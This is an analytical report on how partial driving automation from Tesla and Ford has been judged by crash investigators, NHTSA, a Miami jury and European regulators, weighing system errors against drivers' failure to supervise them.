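Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities give some idea of how much the car, rather than the driver, contributes to safety. Tesla chose routes with many difficult junctions, crossings and roundabouts, and a trained driver intervened when necessary to keep the car safe or within the law. FSD passed 99 percent of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla recorded no events that it considered safety-critical. There were about 2,270 failures over roughly 14,200 miles, or about one every six miles, and FSD failed at 7 percent of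 stop signs.

Some of these failures may be one intervention counted twice, for example at a junction that also had a traffic light. Many would not have led to a crash, the routes were deliberately hard, and the software has changed since. But the tests show how a system can have an excellent collision record and still need frequent intervention in a city.

Tesla tracks driver interventions internally. Former employees told Reuters that screens in its Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, and one said the figure went up and down "like the stock market" without steady improvement. Interventions are an imperfect measure because cautious drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, while inattentive ones miss situations that require it. They are still a better indication than a collision rate of how much work the driver is doing.

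At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive," and added that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics before permitting it. Six months later, Tesla had not permitted it. The statistics could not have justified doing so, because they come from drivers whom the car was prompting to watch the road.

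## What crash investigations show: Ford BlueCruise and other cases

Investigators can often separate the car's errors in a single crash from the driver's failure to catch them, because a modern car may record its speed, alerts, what its sensors detected and where the driver was looking. The NTSB used such records to reconstruct two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The two crashes killed three people, all drivers of the stationary vehicles.

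### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit is 70 mph. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and the Honda was visible from about 400 metres away, which the Ford would cover in 12 seconds at that speed. The Ford's driver was following directions shown on the central screen to a charging station. The distances in the table assume a constant speed.

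| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda | What the car recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | – | Alert: driver has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 | 270 m | Second alert of the same kind |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 to 120 m | Eyes on the screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 to 107 m | Eyes on the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 to 53 m | Eyes on the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 to 40 m | Eyes on the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 to 7 m | Eyes on the screen |
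| 0.2 to 0 | 7 to 0 m | Eyes on the road |

The driver therefore watched the road for one second of the last five, though another passage of the NTSB report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds. The driver monitoring system still rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because any look at the road of 0.2 seconds or more restarted its five-second timer. Each of his looks at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend, but together with the two earlier lapses, they meant that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

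A car braking hard from 74.7 mph needs about 57 metres to stop. If the driver had recognised the stopped car at the start of his first glance, 120 metres away, and braked within a second and a half, he could just have stopped. By the second glance he could only have swerved or reduced the force of the impact. But a stationary car is hard to recognise in 0.4 seconds, because at a distance it looks much like a moving one until its image starts to grow. People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, people watched short clips of driving, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard, and missed 57 percent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

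The second alert came when the Honda was still 270 metres away, nearly five times the braking distance. The driver must have looked up, because that is what ends an alert, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. A shorter timer alone might therefore not have saved the Honda's driver. Under the Euro NCAP rule, which the NTSB considers a better model, the car issues a warning once the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. This driver had reached that total by about the time of the second alert. A system that followed the rule would not have gone on to rate him attentive, but it is unknown whether a third warning would have kept his eyes on the road when the first two had not.

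### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, the Ford hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph. The Elantra's driver had pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota Prius in the left lane to help. The Elantra's driver was getting out when the Ford hit, and the Prius's driver was standing beside the Elantra.

The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been in hands-free mode for about a minute and a half. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car alerted her for looking away. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her eyes on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a cabin-camera photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object with her thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone.

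Investigators tested whether the system could have misclassified looking at a phone as looking at the road. In November 2024, at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, they put a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph and had him hold a phone where the object had been. Whenever he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, the system classed his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, it correctly classed his gaze as off the road. The camera points at the driver's face, so it does not capture what is between the driver's eyes and the windscreen.

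The test recorded 15 looks by one person, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the loophole exists, but not that the driver was reading her phone as she approached the Elantra. Her phone records show no call or text in progress, and investigators never obtained the phone to check whether she was using an app.

The car's sensors also failed to detect the Elantra until just before impact. Two seconds before impact, they were tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, they registered no vehicle ahead. They detected the Elantra at 0.4 seconds, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale that runs to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

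Other causes complicate this case. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired, and a second test found cannabis. Her speed cut the time the Elantra could have been in view from nearly eight seconds to five, and the swerving car may have hidden it for part of that time. Emergency braking would also have been more likely to help at 45 mph, because this model had done well in tests against stopped cars at speeds up to about 50 mph.

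### Weaknesses that mattered and weaknesses that did not

The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance, meaning that the drivers depended on the automation without properly monitoring it. It also criticised several features of Ford's design, only some of which contributed to the crashes.

| Weakness | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| A brief glance restarts the distraction timer | Let the driver keep returning to the screen without another alert | No sign that it mattered |
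| The camera cannot tell a phone in the line of sight from the road | No sign that it mattered | Probably let the driver use a phone without an alert |
| Hands-free mode works well above the speed limit | About 5 mph over; not listed as a cause | About 27 mph over; listed as contributing |
| The driver can switch emergency braking off | It was on | It was on |

As the last row shows, both cars had emergency braking switched on, but it did not act. Requiring emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on seems sensible, but these crashes don't support the case for it, because the requirement would not have changed what happened.

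Ford offers a version of cruise control that reads speed limits from signs and maps, and drivers can let it exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. BlueCruise works with or without it. The NTSB infers that the driver in the Philadelphia roadworks was not using it, because it would have held the car to 65 mph. This assumes the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still showed a limit of 55, which would have allowed 75. Whether or not the driver was using the speed-reading version, Ford's system let an inattentive driver pass through roadworks hands-free at over 70 mph. Making that version compulsory would have helped little without a smaller tolerance.

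Ford replied that investigators had found no defect and that alcohol was a key factor. The company has a good point about alcohol in the Philadelphia crash, because the statement of probable cause lists the driver's impairment before her distraction. Yet the press release from NTSB (2026), which has overreliance on automation in its headline, does not mention alcohol. The point is much weaker for San Antonio, where it was the Honda's driver who had a very high alcohol level. That may explain why the Honda had stopped, but not why the Ford failed to stop. A police officer checked the Ford's driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication, though nobody tested his blood.

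The claim about defects is consistent with all of the investigators' criticisms. They found no mechanical fault in either car, and the distraction timer worked as Ford intended, but they objected to how Ford intended it to work. A car without faults in this sense can still have a monitoring system that classifies a driver as attentive when he has watched the road for one second in five.

### What the investigators asked for

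The NTSB sent its recommendations on 14 April 2026 and asked for replies within 90 days. It wants better crash reporting and recording, and it wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The NTSB says this monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and alert drivers early enough to keep lapses short. It asked Ford to make the same changes to its own monitoring, to require emergency braking to be enabled whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding according to the traffic and the road. It also wants the US Department of Transportation to write design guidelines that include maximum speeds for automation, which in BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph.

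Both recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so they would not change cars already on the road. Ford could probably use a software update to add a timer that resets only after two seconds of attention, but a camera that can detect a phone above the wheel may need new hardware.

The responses to earlier requests give little reason to expect quick action. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE International never responded. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it could write such standards alone. It presented some early research that November, but had made no progress towards a rule by the time of the report.

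A rule that NHTSA has issued may do more for crashes like these. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, by day or night, and must at least begin emergency braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The board cites research suggesting that this lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76 percent to below 1 percent. Better emergency braking reduces the car's errors and does not depend on anyone's attention. It also protects people hit by cars without partial automation.

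### Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph, and was still pressing the pedal after the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

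The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) partly support both men. The driver had engaged FSD, but data from the car indicate that he then pressed the accelerator to 100 percent and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where through traffic must turn right, and the car went straight on. By the time these findings came out, police had arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

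Why he pressed the pedal is still unknown. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. If so, he might well have pressed harder as the car sped up and kept pressing after it hit the house. He may have accelerated on purpose. Or he may have wanted more speed and believed that FSD would still slow down and turn at the junction, which would be mode confusion. According to the police report, he was not drunk. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it did not say in its preliminary findings whether FSD was still steering.

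If investigators find that the driver overrode the software, the software probably didn't cause the car to speed up, but the design could still be unsound. Investigators criticised Ford for letting drivers travel far above the speed limit with automation on, and they could similarly question a design that lets drivers accelerate fully towards a junction where the car has to turn. But drivers sometimes need to override automation in an emergency, so a car that ignored the accelerator would create other dangers.

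The case also shows how crash counts can mislead. The crash appears to meet NHTSA's reporting criteria because someone died and the system was in use shortly beforehand. In the database it would look like any other fatal crash involving partial automation, and only an investigation could reveal how little it has in common with the San Antonio crash.

### Whether drivers were confused about who was in control

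Of the three cases, San Antonio has the best evidence on whether the driver was confused about which mode the system was in, and it suggests that he was not. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He told police that BlueCruise was on, which was true. Earlier in the trip the system had twice dropped from hands-free to hands-on mode, and each time he put his hands on the wheel within two seconds of the alert. He had stopped watching the road closely during an uneventful stretch, which fits automation complacency much better than mode confusion.

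The driver also told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". If he believed that, he was wrong about how well he was supervising the system, and teaching him about BlueCruise's modes would not have helped.

The Philadelphia driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she was doing no more than 64 mph. She may have thought the car needed no supervision, or she may only have been naming a feature she knew was on. The NTSB suggests that she held her phone at the top of the steering wheel to avoid alerts, which would mean she knew she was supposed to watch the road. But investigators could not interview her or find out how well she knew the system, and people also hold phones there in cars that don't monitor the driver.

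The driver in Katy may have mistakenly expected FSD to handle the junction. If so, this would be the only one of the three crashes that a clearer display of what the driver and the system each control might have prevented. Better eye monitoring probably would not have helped, since he could have been looking straight ahead.

### How far an investigation can go

These investigations are especially valuable because they do not depend on what drivers remember or choose to say. Data from the cars corrected the San Antonio driver's account of his attention, the Philadelphia driver's estimate of her speed and the Katy driver's account of the software, all of which were wrong or incomplete. A survey or a police report might have recorded the drivers' versions as fact.

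The data have gaps, though. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise recorder saved nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, the recorder saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show when the car ahead swerved. Investigators also relied on Ford to retrieve and decrypt much of the evidence. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

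To say that automation caused the inattention, we have to judge what the driver would have done without it. That judgement seems sound for San Antonio. A person steering by hand at 75 mph who looked away for more than half of a 30-second period would probably have drifted out of the lane, and most people know this and look up sooner. The judgement is much weaker for Philadelphia. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers account for about 30 percent of US road deaths, and a drunk driver holding a phone at 3 a.m. could easily have hit the Elantra in an ordinary car. BlueCruise might even have kept her in her lane earlier in the journey, but crash data don't include crashes that were avoided.

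The cases also make supervision failures look more common than they are. These crashes happen only when the system makes an error and the driver fails to catch it, so investigators will nearly always find that the driver failed. In all its earlier investigations of partial automation, the NTSB found inattention or distraction caused by overreliance. Before a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes but put detectable force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

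Investigators also never see the errors that drivers caught. If a system makes 100 dangerous errors and drivers catch 99 of them, only the one they missed leads to a crash report. So *m*, the share of errors that drivers miss, can't be calculated from crash reports alone, however many there are.

The reasoning can also become circular. In some of the earlier cases, the NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged because they did not react to an obvious hazard. But some drivers on the Swedish test track hit the obstacle while watching it, because they trusted the car to act. Without eye-tracking data, an investigator could not tell such a driver from one who was daydreaming, even though better monitoring would help only the daydreaming driver.

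In both Ford crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford had just steered around the same stationary vehicles. In San Antonio, that driver was certainly driving manually, since her car had no cruise control. This doesn't show that people avoid such hazards when they drive for themselves. If she had hit the Honda, the crash would not have involved BlueCruise, and the NTSB would probably never have investigated it.

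One case is enough to prove that a safeguard has a flaw, and if fixing it costs little, a regulator doesn't need to wait for a crash rate. But deciding whether drivers should have hands-free systems at all requires knowing how many crashes they prevent. Ford's reports to NHTSA up to December 2025, which are probably incomplete, include three fatal crashes: these two and one involving an F-150 pickup. Whether three is a good record depends on how many miles people have driven with BlueCruise, and the investigation of these two crashes doesn't give that figure.

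## How United States authorities have weighed crashes against driver behaviour

The NTSB can only recommend that Ford or Tesla make changes. NHTSA can press a manufacturer to recall its cars, and a jury can make the company pay damages. NHTSA and juries have both had to decide how far a company is responsible when a driver stops watching the road.

### The defect test

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, so NHTSA checks them only afterwards. On 3 September 2026, for example, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or brake pedal, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

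No federal standard specifies how partial automation must keep a driver attentive, so NHTSA relies on the broader rule that manufacturers must recall and repair cars with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A design that invites foreseeable misuse can count as a defect even if nothing is broken.

This rule applies even to cars that are safer than average. Airbags save many lives, yet carmakers had to recall tens of millions of them because the inflators could explode. Partial automation could likewise prevent more crashes than it causes and still need a recall, if one of its features leads to crashes that a better design would avoid. But replacing an inflator makes nobody less safe, whereas stricter warnings might push some drivers back to manual driving. The overall crash record therefore still has some bearing on which risks are unreasonable.

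NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation. If its concerns remain, it moves to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. After a recall, it may open another inquiry to check whether the remedy worked.

NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot followed the 2016 death in Williston, Florida. AgriNews (2023) reports that the agency criticised Tesla's marketing but closed the case without seeking a recall.

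### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating again in 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the data were insufficient. These included 75 crashes involving early versions of FSD. NHTSA sorted the other 467 into three groups.

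| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The driver's steering switched off lane centring but not cruise control, and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |

Investigators used video and data logs from the frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that, among 109 of these crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. A driver at 70 mph who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard can stop in about the distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. More than half of these crashes therefore seem to have been avoidable,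 even at motorway speed.

Few drivers used that time. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, much like the crash that killed the Williston driver seven years earlier.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring system. NHTSA concluded that there was a "mismatch" between this weak monitoring and a car that did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on. It had also examined other manufacturers' systems and found Tesla to be an outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring and resumed by themselves. NHTSA added that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to trust the system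 too much, whereas most competitors used words such as "assist" or "team". The agency cannot regulate advertising, but it can treat a name as evidence that misuse was foreseeable.

The 111 crashes after a steering override are the clearest evidence of mode confusion on real roads, because the drivers apparently did not notice that lane centring had switched off. In the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 drivers crashed within five seconds of the override.

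Inattention explains the 145 low-grip crashes less well. These cars generally left the lane almost immediately after losing grip, so even an attentive driver would have had little time to react. NHTSA blamed Tesla for letting people use Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's own recommendations. The criticism is fair, but it concerns the system's limits on use and has little to do with drivers' attention.

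### Why NHTSA did not rely on crash rates

Manufacturers' crash data were incomplete and collected in different ways, so NHTSA gave weight to the circumstances of each crash, such as whether the driver could have avoided it. It says it did not rely on a "simplistic crash rate comparison" between Tesla and its competitors. Tesla learned of crashes mostly when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags inflate in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. Most of the other manufacturers waited for customers to file claims. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla's cars had sent the company no data.

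This is a good reason not to compare Tesla with other makes, but a weaker reason not to compare Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas, because the same gaps affect both. The closing documents contain no such comparison. At the rate Musk quoted in 2016, one death per 89 million miles, ordinary driving would produce 14 deaths, the number in the frontal crashes, in about 1.2 billion miles. NHTSA did not publish the distance driven on Autopilot, so readers can't tell whether 14 deaths is a bad record for it.

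The late-braking figure also has no comparison with manual driving and, like the NTSB's cases, leaves out drivers who reacted in time. NHTSA's evidence shows that Autopilot's safeguards let inattentive drivers continue until they crashed, but not how much of the inattention Autopilot caused.

### The recall and what it changed

NHTSA began reviewing its findings with Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not accept the findings but agreed to the recall, according to techyes' *Tesla autopilot recall nhtsa software safety problems*.

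Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, an accidental steering override also cancels cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.
- Monitoring became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
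- Monitoring also became stricter just after a driver switches Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

The single-pull setting would have addressed the mode confusion, but it was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. In the same article, Missy Cummings, who later testified against Tesla in Miami, suggested that NHTSA's preference for voluntary recalls had given Tesla bargaining power. Her suggestion is speculation, but an optional repair for a defect does look like a compromise.

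NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the remedy the same day. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of traction and five followed a steering override. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had issued separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why it had left them out of the recall.

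Twenty crashes in a little over four months is about five a month. Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or about 17 a month, so the later count does not show that the remedy failed. But the apparent improvement could be largely an artefact, because the later count was preliminary and covered only updated cars, whose number was still growing.

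NHTSA asked Tesla for the information needed to settle this: weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and a list of crashes. With these figures, NHTSA could compare similar cars before and after their safeguards changed, a kind of evidence the safeguard ratings lack. Tesla's answer was due in July 2024. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result or closed the inquiry.

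By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A car counts as remedied once it has the software, even if the owner has never switched on the single-pull setting, so this figure is little evidence of how drivers behave.

### The closure of the Smart Summon case

Actually Smart Summon lets an owner use a phone to call a Tesla across a car park. Tesla classes it as Level 2, because the person with the phone must watch the car and stop it if necessary. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars. Most of the crashes were into gates, bollards and parked cars, and nobody was hurt.

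Poor supervision contributed here too. The app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they often could not tell that it was about to hit something. In two crashes in snowy car parks, the app's video showed that snow was blocking a camera, but neither user stopped the car. Tesla responded with six software updates that improved how the car detects blocked cameras, gates and other objects. The updates were not designed to make users more attentive.

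NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. It said they occurred in a fraction of 1 percent of "millions" of sessions. If there were at least two million sessions, that is at most one reported incident in about 12,600 sessions, although owners probably don't report every scratch. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

### A principle that could fit both decisions

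NHTSA had evidence in both cases that users failed to catch the car's errors, so poor supervision alone cannot explain why only one led to a recall. The number of crashes does not explain it either, since NHTSA has taken its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which is based on nine crashes, further than the Smart Summon case.

| Investigation | Cars | Crashes counted | People killed or injured | Latest known status |
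|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 2.03 million | 467 | 14 killed, 54 injured | Recall in December 2023; inquiry into the remedy apparently open |
| Smart Summon | 2.59 million | 97 | None | Closed in April 2026 |
| FSD, traffic violations | 2.88 million | 14 | 23 injured | Preliminary evaluation since October 2025 |
| FSD, poor visibility | 3.20 million | 9 | 1 killed, 1 injured | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |

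The harm done so far fits NHTSA's decisions better, but not perfectly. In the cases NHTSA studied in detail, 55 crashes after a steering override caused only one injury, yet NHTSA still treated them as part of the defect. The harm that could easily have happened fits best. A car that drifts out of its lane at motorway speed can kill several people, while one that rolls slowly into a bollard is unlikely to hurt anyone.

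On this reading, NHTSA first considers how severe the likely crash is, then whether the driver's failure was foreseeable and whether a better design would have prevented it. The agency has never stated this as a rule. It has also been inconsistent in accounting for how much a system is used, citing the number of sessions when it closed the Smart Summon case but no mileage when it found a defect in Autopilot. This difference is defensible if a pattern of avoidable deaths is unreasonable however low the death rate, but someone who judges systems by their crash record would not accept that premise.

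The two decisions are harder to reconcile on software updates. NHTSA questioned Tesla for fixing some Autopilot problems outside the recall, then accepted six updates to Smart Summon without any recall. The likely explanation is again that NHTSA saw no unreasonable risk from Smart Summon in car parks.

### Full Self-Driving and traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of cars that had broken traffic laws with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, most of which involved running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. In six reported crashes FSD drove into a junction against a red light, in some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable error, and Tesla has since acted to correct it.

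These are errors by the system, but NHTSA is asking in particular whether they "forestall the driver's supervision". A driver waiting at a red light has no reason to expect the car to set off, and may have only a moment to brake when it does. Even attentive people will therefore miss a high share of errors like this (*m* in the earlier formula). Stricter eye monitoring would not help much, but better software would, and a display that shows what the car is about to do might.

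NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect to cover both the illegal manoeuvre and any failure to warn the driver of it in time. It requires Tesla to say, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA had received 62 complaints by the time it issued the request. NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings on the matter by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case since.

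### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Sun glare, fog and dust can blind the cameras that FSD relies on. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents under review.

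In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla began work on an improvement in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis was that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

This investigation concerns both the system's errors and the driver's supervision. A blinded camera causes the error, and a missing alert makes the driver less likely to catch it. Drivers can often see fog or glare, but not whether the software is still working properly in it. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening.

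In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency asks what Tesla knows about how well owners understand the system's limits, which activities the company considers acceptable while FSD is on, and which kinds of misuse it considered during development.

NHTSA lists 15 public statements, mostly posts by Tesla or Elon Musk on X, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the car has. In one, Musk answered a driver who asked about texting at the wheel with "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, he shared a video of a driver making espresso and sitting with legs crossed, away from the pedals. If Tesla encouraged this behaviour, it will find it hard to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

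Tesla had to reply by 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation since then.

NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, and about two dozen people died in those crashes, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The investigation of the crash in Katy, Texas, is among the latest.

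### A jury divides the blame

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest (*Benavides v. Tesla*).

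Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A jury can divide responsibility between the carmaker and the driver, which suits a crash that happened because the car did not stop and the driver was not looking. NHTSA, by contrast, has to decide whether a defect exists, however careless the driver was.

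Tesla has appealed. In a 9 July 2026 brief, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, and capping it at three times that share would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. But the award is only 1.5 times the full loss, which is about $130 million, since Tesla's share was 33 percent. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

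### Whether to wait for outcomes

The three attorneys general argue that very large punitive awards discourage innovation that benefits society. Their argument is strongest where a company cannot tell in advance what the law requires. It is weaker for Autopilot, because NHTSA found that other manufacturers were already selling partial automation with more suitable safeguards. Pressure to match those safeguards would not have stopped anyone from developing the technology.

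Musk's argument that delay leads to deaths is stronger, though it counts much more against banning FSD than against repairing it. If Tesla's comparison within its own fleet is roughly right, FSD users had about 370 fewer major collisions in ten months than manual driving would have produced, against nine known crashes in poor visibility over a longer period. Withdrawing FSD because of those nine would then do more harm than good. But NHTSA has not proposed withdrawal, and Tesla could restore a chime or improve an alert without losing the benefit, unless the change annoyed many drivers into switching FSD off.

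NHTSA's handling of Smart Summon supports a more modest version of the outcome-based view, that a company does not have to prevent every misuse if the consequences are trivial. Few critics of partial automation would want the agency to spend years on minor bumper damage.

The main objection to judging these systems by their crashes is that people have to be hurt first. The NTSB takes this view, and asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation instead of waiting for defects to appear. Tesla recalled Autopilot more than seven years after the Williston death. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later. Such delays are partly due to the defect test, but the test does not require them. The legal standard is based on risk, so NHTSA could in principle act on a test of a car in fog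 before anyone crashed. In practice, complaints or crash reports prompted all four investigations in the table.

A further objection is that the crash data are thin. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes in federal records in November and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. NHTSA's own information is also incomplete. Tesla told the agency that limits in the company's data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes that crashes in poor visibility may have gone unreported as a result.

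To try to fill one of the gaps, NHTSA asked Tesla in its July letter for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided between FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. With those figures and a reliable count of crashes, the agency could calculate crash rates itself, though Tesla may ask it to keep the figures confidential.

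## The European decision on Tesla's system

In Europe, Tesla needed an authority's approval before ordinary drivers could use FSD, whereas in the United States it could sell the system first and answer NHTSA's questions afterwards. European officials therefore had to decide in advance how much weight to give the system's crash record and how much to give how well drivers supervise it.

### The rule and the way round it

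A Level 2 system sold in the EU normally has to comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. Governments negotiate it at the UN Economic Commission for Europe in Geneva. Much of it is meant to keep the driver engaged. It requires the car to ask for hands on the wheel in many situations, restricts the manoeuvres the car may start by itself, and blocks them when the driver seems disengaged. Traficom (2026) explains that manufacturers could already get approval for systems that steer while the driver holds the wheel and for hands-free driving on motorways. Tesla wanted hands-free driving on ordinary roads too.

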